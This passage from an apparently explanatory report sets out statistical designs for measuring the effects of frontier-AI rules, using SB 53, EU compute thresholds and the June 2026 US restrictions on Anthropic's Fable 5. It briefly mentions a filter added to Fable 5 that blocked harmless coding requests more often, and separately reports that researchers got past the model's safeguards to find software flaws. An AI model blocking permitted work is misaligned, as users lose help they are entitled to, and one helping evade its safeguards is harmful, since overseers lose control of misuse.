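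Suppose a developer's interval between models is 120 days for eight quarters. The developer then adopts a new training method, and the interval falls by 10 days each quarter, to 110, 100, 90 and 80 days. A straight line fitted to all twelve quarters predicts 91 days for the next one. If the rule has no effect and the acceleration continues, the actual interval is 70 days. An analyst using this line would wrongly attribute the 21-day difference to the rule, and the end-of-sample test would return its lowest possible p-value, 1/13. A line fitted to only the last four quarters would have predicted 70 days.

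Something like this happened in AI. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its rivals soon released similar models. Developers could now improve a model substantially without first training a new base model. Training runs also grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 25 times as much computing power to train Grok 4, released in 2025, as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The new training method could shorten the time between releases, while larger training runs could lengthen it because they may take longer.

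Rivals' launches cause sudden shifts in release timing too. Suppose one of the four laboratories that released models within a month in late 2025 had moved its launch forward by 15 days in response to a rival, then released its next model on schedule. The last interval before the law would be 15 days shorter than normal, and the next one 15 days longer. Comparing the two would show a 30-day delay that the law did not cause.

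The stationarity assumption is therefore doubtful for any developer's release intervals from 2023 to 2026. It is more believable for the gap between a developer and its synthetic version, because subtracting the synthetic version, which is built from rivals, removes shocks that affect all developers equally. But using rivals brings back the problem that they may react to the rule themselves. An analyst can instead choose a shorter, steadier period, but that raises the lowest possible p-value. With six quarters before the rule and one after, the lowest possible p-value is 1/7, or 0.14.

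### Placebo dates and placebo outcomes

A placebo date is a date on which no rule began. If a design shows an effect at that date, it is probably measuring something other than the rule. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used 1975 as a placebo date for German reunification, and synthetic West Germany kept following the real one until 1990.

For SB 53, the analyst should use only data from before July 2025, when the bill gained its disclosure duties. Two dates would be especially useful:

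- 1 January 2025. An apparent effect here would suggest that developers regularly rush to launch before the new year or slow down after it.
- 1 October 2024. This was soon after o1's release, so an effect would suggest that the design mistakes a new training method for a rule. It was also days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which makes a positive result harder to interpret.

The analyst should compare the size of the placebo effects with the real estimate, not just check whether they are statistically significant. If the placebo dates give effects of −25 and +18 days, an estimate of +20 days for SB 53 is weak evidence that the law had an effect. Finding no effect at either placebo date would be only mildly reassuring, because a record this short has few dates to test.

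A placebo outcome is one that the rule should not affect but other shocks would. An example is the time between releases of a covered company's image or speech models, if those models are too small to need a report under SB 53. If these intervals lengthen as much as the intervals between its flagship releases, a company-wide cause such as a reorganisation is a more likely explanation than the law. If they shorten while the flagship intervals lengthen, the company may have moved staff to products the law does not cover, which would be a real effect of the law.

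Another candidate is the improvement in benchmark scores between a company's last model of 2025 and a model it released in January 2026. The company must have done most of the training before the law took effect, so a sudden jump would point to a change in technology, which could also have moved the release date.

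## Using size thresholds, phased dates and random selection

The way a rule assigns duties can create a comparison group. If a law covers only models above a certain size, an analyst can compare models just above the threshold with models just below it. If duties begin on different dates for different developers, those still waiting can show what the others would have done without the duties. If a regulator assigns duties by lot, the groups with and without them differ only by chance. Current AI laws use size thresholds and phased dates, but few developers are near the thresholds, and each date applies to nearly the same companies.

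### Comparing models on either side of a line

Regression discontinuity compares outcomes on the two sides of a cutoff. If x is a model's size and c is the line,

effect at the line = average outcome just above c − average outcome just below c

where "just" means as x gets arbitrarily close to c. The difference equals the average of Y(1) − Y(0) for models at the line if the continuity assumption holds. This assumption states that average Y(0) and average Y(1) both change smoothly as size passes c, so that nothing except the rule changes abruptly there.

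In practice, the analyst has to use models some distance from the size threshold. Suppose developers test models at half the threshold size for 25 days and models at twice the threshold size for 47. If testing time rises by 5 days with each doubling of size on both sides, it is 30 days just below the threshold and 42 just above. The rule's effect is therefore 12 days, and the other 10 days of the 22-day gap come from size. This result applies only to models at the threshold, and the effect on a model 50 times larger could be very different.

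The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 training operations. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above it by mid-2025, six of them with estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Two of the six came from Inflection and the others from Mistral, Huawei, Zhipu and Aramco, so an effect measured at this threshold would mostly describe developers outside the leading group. All six appeared before the EU duties began, so a study would need newer models.

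The size estimates are often too rough for this design. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch may estimate training compute from benchmark scores. In a check on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. With errors this large, a model estimated to be just below the line is almost as likely to be covered as one estimated to be just above it, so outcomes would show no jump at the estimated line, however large the rule's effect.

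Crossing the EU line does not fully determine a model's status either. Under the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, a provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate smaller models. An analyst can correct for this by dividing the jump in the outcome at the line by the jump in the share of models under the duties. If that share rises from 10% to 90%, a 12-day jump in the outcome implies an effect of 12/0.8 = 15 days on the models whose status depends on the line.

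Even fewer models are near SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) noted that few companies had publicly disclosed passing it. The first model Epoch estimated to be above the threshold, xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025, used 4.6 times that amount. The threshold also distinguishes between developers more than between models. A company that has trained one model above it remains a frontier developer when it releases a smaller one, and only the report on each new model depends on that model's size.

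The $500 million revenue threshold has the same problem, because fast-growing companies pass it quickly. A company whose revenue triples from $300 million one calendar year to $900 million the next never has annual revenue close to $500 million. The three state laws also share this threshold, so once all are in force, an analyst could not use it to separate their effects.

According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to address opposition. If they chose the new figure to spare particular companies, those just below it may differ from those just above it in how much the law would have burdened them.

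### Choosing a side

Regression discontinuity can still work if developers do some planning around a threshold, as long as they can't control exactly where their models fall relative to it. But AI developers have a lot of control over training compute. Under the EU guidelines, they should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

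Developers can also affect the compute total that is compared with the threshold. The guidelines allow providers to report an estimate if, in their best judgement, its error is no more than 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 0.9 × 10^25 operations could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The total need not include compute used for evaluations, failed experiments or the larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one. A company could train a large parent for internal use and sell a distilled version that stays below the threshold.

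If the developers with the most to hide stay below the threshold, the two sides differ for reasons other than the rule, and the continuity assumption fails. A standard way to check for this is to test whether the number of models changes abruptly at the threshold.

SB 53 may eventually make this easier to check. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Under the act's text in AGORA, the department is to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether they will be covered. Verifiable definitions would help an analyst measure size, but knowing in advance would make it easier for developers to choose which side of the threshold to be on.

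### What an excess below the line would reveal

Avoidance spoils regression discontinuity but is itself an effect of the rule. Bunching analysis measures it from the excess of models just under a threshold:

1. Sort models into size ranges and count them.
2. Leave out the ranges close to the line, where avoidance could have changed the count.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts and use it to predict the counts in the ranges left out.
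4. Subtract the predicted count from the actual one.

| Training compute, as a share of the line | Models counted (invented) | Predicted without the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–64% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 64–80% | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 80–100% | 18 | 10 | +8 |
| 100–125% | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| 125–156% | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 156–195% | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Here there are eight more models than expected just below the line and eight fewer above it, which is the pattern we should see if developers are avoiding the rule. The shortfall extends to 156% of the line, so some developers may have cut a model's compute by as much as 36% to stay under it. If the rule had no effect and ten models were expected just below the line, 18 or more would appear there by chance about 1.4% of the time.

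Real counts would be much smaller. If two models were expected just below the threshold, an analyst would need to see six to reject chance as the explanation at the 5% level.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published bunching analysis of either compute line. Epoch's list of 33 models can't supply one because it doesn't count models below the EU line. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below the line but can't confidently rule out. One of the six models clustered just above 10^25 is there by assumption, which weakens the cluster as evidence that developers aren't avoiding the line. Inflection's description of Inflection-2.5 implied 8.4 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor.

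Epoch's wider database of more than 3,700 models could supply counts on both sides of the threshold. But twofold errors in the compute estimates would spread any excess of models at 80–100% of the threshold across several neighbouring ranges. An analyst could use only models with precise estimates, but just nine of the 33 have them. Epoch also had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. A developer just above a threshold has a reason not to publish its model's compute, and in the counts that model would look the same as one that was never trained at that size.

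The predicted counts are also hard to estimate, because training runs keep growing and a curve based on older models would be out of date. A forecast made before the rule could help. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), published before SB 53 gained its disclosure duties, projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. But if the actual number were 20, an analyst couldn't say whether developers had avoided the threshold or their training runs had grown more slowly than expected.

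Avoidance seems most likely among mid-sized companies near the EU threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A company that expected the threshold to rise could keep one model small and train a larger one later. This would appear as bunching below the threshold, even though the company had only postponed the larger model.

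### When duties begin on different dates

Researchers use staggered difference-in-differences to study rules that reach different units at different times. Its estimates can be wrong when developers already covered by the rule serve as controls. In the invented example below, both developers would have taken 100 days between releases without the rule. The rule adds 10 days in a developer's first period under it and 30 days in the second.

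| Days between releases (invented) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, covered from period 2 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Developer B, covered from period 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Between periods 1 and 2, A's interval rises by 10 days and B's does not change, which correctly gives an effect of +10 days. Between periods 2 and 3, the rule starts to cover B, and B's interval rises by 10 days. A's interval rises by another 20 days because the rule's effect on it is still growing. Using A as the control gives 10 − 20 = −10 days, so the rule seems to shorten intervals even though it lengthens both.

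The usual regression, which gives each developer and each period its own constant, averages these two comparisons and estimates an effect of zero. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that this regression is in general a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons, including the faulty ones. The remedy is to use as controls only developers that are not yet covered. In the example, this recovers the +10 but cannot estimate the later +30, because every developer is covered by period 3.

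An evaluation based on phased dates needs different developers to start at different times. EU duties began in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with the New York and Illinois laws following in 2027, but these four dates provide little more information than one because the laws add duties to the same companies. The developers SB 53 most clearly covers already had EU duties for their new models when it took effect, and they will already be under SB 53 when the New York and Illinois laws begin. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the Illinois law is expected to cover only a handful of companies for now.

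The Illinois duties also take effect in two steps. Annual disclosure statements and a ban on false statements apply from January 2027. Frameworks, reports on new models, incident reporting and audits follow in January 2028. Most of the 2028 duties repeat ones that these companies already have in California. The exception is the audits, which every large developer will face from the same day.

Companies that grow past the revenue threshold in different years will have different start dates. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027. In Illinois, a company that reaches that status after audits begin has 90 days to hire an auditor, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. However, each start date would come just after a year of rapid growth, which could itself change release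 timing.

The EU also phases in its duties according to when a model went on sale. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the EU's 2026 amendments kept that deadline, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one main training run as a single model. A version released in 2026 may therefore have the later deadline if its base model went on sale before the cutoff. An analyst who sorted versions by release date would put that version in the wrong group, and developers rarely say which training run a version came from. The later deadline also gives developers a reason to keep improving an old base model instead of training a new one.

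### Two rules that regulators tested by selection

Regulators have sometimes used a lottery or a similar procedure to decide who is subject to a rule first. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to know whether its limits on short selling were useful. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. The limits, called price tests, restricted these sales while a share's price was falling.

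Under Regulation SHO, the SEC sorted the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, by exchange and trading volume and picked every third one. From May 2005, it suspended short-sale price tests for these almost 1,000 pilot stocks and kept the tests for the rest. The selection was mechanical rather than random, but companies could not influence it. Diether, Lee and Werner (2009), in *It's SHO Time!*, found that short selling increased in the pilot stocks while daily returns and volatility did not change. The SEC abolished the price tests for all stocks in July 2007.

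Other researchers then reused the pilot to study different outcomes. *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) found that pilot companies manipulated their reported earnings less during the experiment and went back to their earlier behaviour afterwards. But *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023) corrected for the number of outcomes researchers had tested and concluded that many published effects may be false positives. A randomised AI rule would attract similar reuse, so the regulator should name its main outcomes in advance.

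The other precedent is an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, which gave the auditors a reason to please them. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this for 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473. For two years, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

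Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, so the reports showed bunching that was absent from the actual pollution. If AI developers' self-reported compute bunched below a threshold, an analyst would likewise need to determine whether developers had limited their compute or misreported it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

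*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran in Gujarat over the same period. Doubling the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants improved compliance only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors had already been choosing the worst polluters to visit, and the extra random visits found fewer serious violations.

### Drawing lots among AI developers

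Developers in Illinois will also hire their own auditors, so the state could adapt the Gujarat design by assigning auditors to some developers at random and repeating some of the auditors' tests. It could also randomise the timing of audits, for example by drawing lots in 2028 to decide which companies are audited in the first half of the year and which in the second. Every company would still be audited once. Until July, the companies still waiting would show what the others would have done without an audit, unless expecting one had already changed their behaviour.

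A lottery makes a permutation test valid without assumptions about how developers vary, but with five developers the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. A lottery also doesn't prevent spillovers. If an audit delays OpenAI's next model, Anthropic may change its own plans whether or not it has been audited.

Europe has a larger group of companies to study. On 29 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Suppose the office had instead written to 15 randomly chosen companies at once and to another 15 three months later. If 20% of companies publish a summary within three months without a request and 70% do with one, the comparison would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference.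 However, it would measure only the effect of enforcement on disclosure, and most of these companies probably don't compete at the frontier.

Randomising is easier to defend when the regulator can't cover every company at once, because some must go first and a lottery favours none of them. It is harder to defend when delay leaves the public exposed to a risk that the duty would have reduced, or when going first makes a company lose its lead. Randomly varying the month of an annual audit, and swapping the order the following year, would limit both objections. The SEC's pilot was easier to defend because it lifted a restriction instead of imposing one.

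The law also has to allow random selection. The SEC could suspend its price tests because they were its own rules. SB 53 sets its duties and start date by statute, and the legislature removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covers. California would therefore probably need a new law to phase in duties by lot. The AI Office has more freedom over the order of its information requests because it can issue them when it sees a need, but the EU principle of equal treatment would still require it to justify treating similar companies differently.

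### Randomising by model release

A regulator could randomly assign each new model to a short or a long review. Four developers that each release four major models a year would provide 16 releases a year. If the regulator pairs releases within each developer and randomly gives one of each pair the long review, the eight pairs allow 2^8 = 256 possible assignments, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. Pairing also removes lasting differences between companies from the comparison.

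If release timing varies by 20 days from one model to the next, a year of such a lottery could reliably detect an effect of about 30 days, and two years could detect an effect of about 21 days. With the same variation, a comparison of five covered developers with three uncovered ones could reliably detect an effect only if it were about 50 days or more.

These figures rely on the assumption that the review of one model does not affect the next, which is doubtful for release intervals. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days and every second model gets a review that delays it by 30 days. The intervals then alternate between 90 and 30 days, a difference of 60 days, which is twice the true delay. The regulator should measure the time from a model's submission to its release, which it could record itself.

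The regulator should also wait to draw lots until the developer has committed to a particular model. A developer that knows its next model will get the short review can save its riskiest model for that slot. The EU's notification would be a convenient time for the draw, because it normally arrives before training is complete. But the EU counts all versions from one main training run as a single model, so there would be fewer units to randomize than releases.

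A lottery that assigns rules to each release can only test duties that apply to individual models, such as reviews and reports. Whistleblower protections and safety frameworks apply to the whole company, so they can't be switched on for one model and off for the next. The lottery also wouldn't measure the full effect on competition, because rivals react to a delayed launch regardless of which review their own models get. To include those reactions, the regulator could randomly choose one review length for the whole industry each quarter and compare quarters. Each quarter would count as one observation, so four years would provide only 16.

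## Studying sudden announcements over short periods

A government can also create a usable comparison by acting without warning. If developers had no time to prepare for an order, an analyst can compare the few days after it with the few days before, since little else has time to change in that window. This is called an event study. Economists mostly use event studies for share prices, but the method works for anything recorded daily, such as how much customers use each developer's models.

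### How an event study works

The method has four steps:

1. Find the moment when the news became public.
2. Choose the window, the days over which the news should have its effect.
3. Use data from before the window to estimate a normal return, the return the share would have had without the news. A common model is normal return = a + b × market return.
4. Subtract the normal return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, and its sum over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.

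Suppose a government restricts one developer on a Friday evening. A listed rival's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, so a is 0 and b is 1.5.

| Trading day (invented) | Market return | Rival's normal return | Rival's actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −2% | −3% | +1% | +4% |
| Tuesday | +1% | +1.5% | +2.5% | +1% |

If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, Monday's +4% is two standard deviations from zero, which is just significant at the 5% level. Over two days the standard deviation is 2% × √2, or 2.8%, so the cumulative abnormal return of +5% is not significant. Over ten days, only a total of about 12% or more would be significant. Because the result depends on the window, the analyst should fix the window before looking at the returns.

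Daily data provide more periods to compare with the event than quarterly release data do. An analyst who ranks the event day against 99 ordinary days can get a p-value as low as 0.01, whereas ranking the event quarter against twelve earlier quarters of releases can't give one below 0.077.

The main assumption is that nothing else affected the rival's share price during the window. If a bank also upgraded the rival's shares on Monday, and the upgrade raised the price by 3 points, the order's effect that day was only 1 point.

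The news must also be a surprise, because prices already reflect what investors expect:

return on the announcement = (1 − probability investors already gave it) × full effect

If investors gave Newsom a 90% chance of signing SB 53, and the law would lower a company's value by 5%, his signature would lower its share price by only 0.5%. Laws that pass through a legislature in public are therefore poor subjects for event studies, which work better on sudden orders such as the one the US government issued in June 2026.

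### The orders and restrictions of June 2026

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
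| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that the government will approve GPT-5.6's first customers one by one |
| 26 June | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6; the government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its order; Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, after 19 days |
| About 10 July | OpenAI's restricted release ends, after roughly two weeks |

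The executive order is a weak candidate for an event study. It was addressed to every frontier developer, and its framework was not ready until August. At least one developer also expected it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of work with officials on the approach behind the order, implying that the work began in April.

The order of 12 June was much closer to a sudden shock to one developer. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, after US stock markets had closed, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, though its other models stayed on sale.

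But rivals could also take the order as a sign of how their own models might be treated. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, who expected people to see future OpenAI and Google models as security risks too. If OpenAI had delayed a launch in late June, it might have done so because it faced less competition or because it wanted to avoid a similar order.

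The limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to use. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The model had no customers yet, so there is no earlier usage to compare against. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also gives the company's uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so OpenAI might have delayed access for some customers even without the government's request. Rivals also knew the restriction would be short, because OpenAI promised general availability within weeks.

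### Looking for rivals' reactions

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of how rivals' usage, prices or launches changed during these restrictions. In Hua's study of programmers, the only one found that uses the withdrawal of Fable 5, some users moved to Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Fable 5's share of the programmers' Claude-assisted code proposals fell from 82.3% in the three days before the order to 0.9% during the withdrawal, when Opus 4.8's share was 74.6%. Hua identified models from a line that Anthropic's coding tool adds, so these shares don't measure how many users moved to OpenAI or Google.

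In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the same programmers' proposals named it. By then Anthropic had launched Sonnet 5, limited how much of a subscription customers could use on Fable 5, and added a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often. Any losses for rivals in July may therefore not match their gains in June.

Records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, could show customers moving between developers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* uses daily records for each account and model, and seven in ten accounts use at least two providers. Those records end in April 2026, so an analyst would need to extend them to July. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, so the data would probably overstate how many customers moved.

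Any such study would have to allow for a steep trend. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. At that average pace of 1.5 percentage points a week, their share would have fallen by about 4 points in 19 days even without the order.

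Prices and safety commitments are no easier to interpret. On 26 June OpenAI announced that a mid-sized version of GPT-5.6 would perform about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Developers often cut the price of a given level of performance when they launch a new generation, so this may not have been a bid for Anthropic's stranded customers. On 30 June Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and computing power for testing. These promises came out of talks with the government that had restricted it, so they are weak evidence of how rivals reacted. However, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for rating such workarounds, which suggests that rivals reacted partly by cooperating.

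### Why the June effects can't be separated

Two of the dates include more than one event. On 26 June the government restricted OpenAI's new model, which should have helped a rival such as Google, but it also eased its restriction on Anthropic's model, which should have hurt that rival. On 30 June the government lifted the rest of its restriction on Anthropic's model and Anthropic launched another model, both of which strengthened Anthropic against its rivals. An event study of either day would measure only the combined effect.

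Longer periods don't help much. Suppose Google's usage was 6% above its trend from 15 to 23 June, when only Anthropic was restricted, 9% above from 26 to 30 June, when both companies were, and 5% above in early July, when only OpenAI was. The first two periods imply that restricting OpenAI added 3 points to Google's usage, but the third implies 5. The extra 2 points could come from former Fable 5 users who stayed with Google, or from more OpenAI customers losing patience and switching. We can't tell which from these data, and the calculation doesn't account for any other launches that month.

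One of those launches confounds the most dramatic market reaction. Shares in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, closed at HK$1,097 on Friday 12 June, hours before the order, and at HK$1,457 on Monday, a rise of 32.8%. Quartz (2026) attributed the rise to the order, while Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* attributed it to Zhipu's new model. The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump as Wall Street bets China AI fills the Anthropic* (2026) reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America had raised their bets on the company. All of this news reached the market in one trading day, so even a one-day window includes it.

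The normal return is also uncertain. According to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026), Zhipu's shares had fallen 45% from their peak on 29 May, before some large early investors could first sell. A model fitted to those two weeks would predict a fall of about 6% on Monday, so the abnormal return would be about 39%. With a model that predicts no change, it would be 33%.

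Zhipu's shares fell by 35% over two days in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong competing model, Kimi K3. If a rival's launch can move the shares that much, Zhipu's own launch could account for all of the June rise.

### Market reactions to model releases

Taboga compares the market's reactions to Kimi K3 and to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released on 20 January 2025. Both models were close to the best American ones at the time. The table gives simple price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last.

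| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of the price of OpenAI's closest model, and its reported training costs were very low. Taboga argues that investors therefore expected developers to need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was priced much closer to its American rivals, so the news was that one more company could compete with them. Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell similar models and have few other businesses, lost the most.

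Taboga did not estimate normal returns. As a crude substitute, subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Nvidia's leaves a loss of 14.0% after DeepSeek R1 but only 1.5% after Kimi K3. Both windows were during an earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore calls the returns descriptive, not causal. The window for DeepSeek R1 starts four days after the release, when prices moved. Choosing a window this way makes a large return more likely even if the release had no effect.

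Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash soon after Kimi K3, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3. Taboga found no public evidence for some commentators' suspicion that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments. The date of Opus 5 doesn't support the suspicion either. It came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and the two previous Opus intervals were 70 and 42 days, so Anthropic may have kept to its usual pace.

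*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* averages over many launches, which reduces the influence of unrelated news on any one day. It ranks US companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the top fifth with the bottom fifth around 29 releases by frontier developers. From the release date to five trading days later, the top fifth gained 1.7% more. Adjusting for company size, recent performance and other characteristics that predict returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Almost half of the raw gap therefore depended on the model of normal returns.

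The gap had also started to widen before the releases. Investors may have expected them, or other good news about AI may have come first. Most of the companies in the study use AI or supply its developers, so the result shows which companies investors expect to benefit from better models, not how one developer reacts to another's release.

When releases are frequent, few event windows are free of overlap with another. The study plots returns over 16 trading days, from five days before each release to ten days after. Without overlap, 29 such windows would fill 464 of the roughly 540 trading days in its sample.

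*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of US government bond yields around model releases, handles overlap with a regression. It estimates an average effect for each day before and after a release, and counts a day twice if it falls in two releases' windows. If one model comes out on Monday and another on Tuesday, the regression treats Tuesday's change in yields as the sum of the second release's first-day effect and the first release's second-day effect. Releases that don't overlap show how large each effect usually is. This works because there are many releases and the regression assumes they have similar effects. There was only one order like that of 12 June, so no other event can show what the second week after such an order would normally look like.

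### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In spring 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 GitHub users in all. The data cover the eight weeks before the ban, the ban and the four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced the amount of code work by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Regaining it raised activities such as reviewing other people's code by 9.6%.

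Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study of the same ban compared only the four days before it with the four days after, and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of work. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because programmers design, write, test and revise over weeks. A short window keeps out other events but misses slow effects. AI developers plan releases over months, so a window of a few days is much better suited to studying prices and usage than testing or training.

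Over the longer window, anything else that changed Italian programmers' work that month would look like an effect of the ban, because only Italy was under it. Some programmers could also have reached ChatGPT through a foreign connection or switched to another model. Bonabi and colleagues checked for both and concluded that neither mattered much.

Neither study measured how OpenAI's competitors reacted. Comparing countries would not help much in measuring their reactions, because a developer usually has one launch schedule for many countries.

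### What share prices reveal about conduct

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, not how the company will earn them. If a rule restricts one developer and a rival's shares rise, investors may expect the rival to raise prices, win customers, or release its next model later because it faces less pressure. These behaviours are very different, but each could produce the same rise in share price, and investors can also be wrong about what the rival will do.

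Most of the relevant developers had no ordinary share price in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so no stock exchange listed their shares. Cryptocurrency exchanges did offer futures tied to the two companies' expected value at a listing. The prices of these futures fell by 5.0% and 1.8% after Kimi K3's release, but Taboga warns that thin trading makes these prices less informative.

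Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but AI models are only part of its business. Suppose they account for 10% of its value and an order against Anthropic raises the value of that part by 5%. Alphabet's shares would rise by 0.5%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. If that stake is 3% of Alphabet's value and falls by 10%, the rise shrinks to 0.2%. Amazon owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so their shares have the same problem.

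### Temporary orders and standing rules

Investors should react far less to a short restriction than to a permanent one. A company that makes no profit for 19 days loses about 5% of a year's profit, which is about 0.3% of its value if its shares are worth 20 years of profit. A standing rule that cut profit by 5% every year would lower its value by 5%. A large market reaction to a temporary order therefore mostly shows that investors expect it to last or to be repeated.

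Developers may also respond differently to a short restriction than to a permanent one. In three weeks, a rival can offer a discount that it could not afford for three years, or bring forward a model that is nearly ready, but it can't train a new model or build a data centre. It may also be unable to serve the customers who want to switch. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A study of the 19 days could therefore find that rivals gained few customers even if a permanent restriction would have brought them many.

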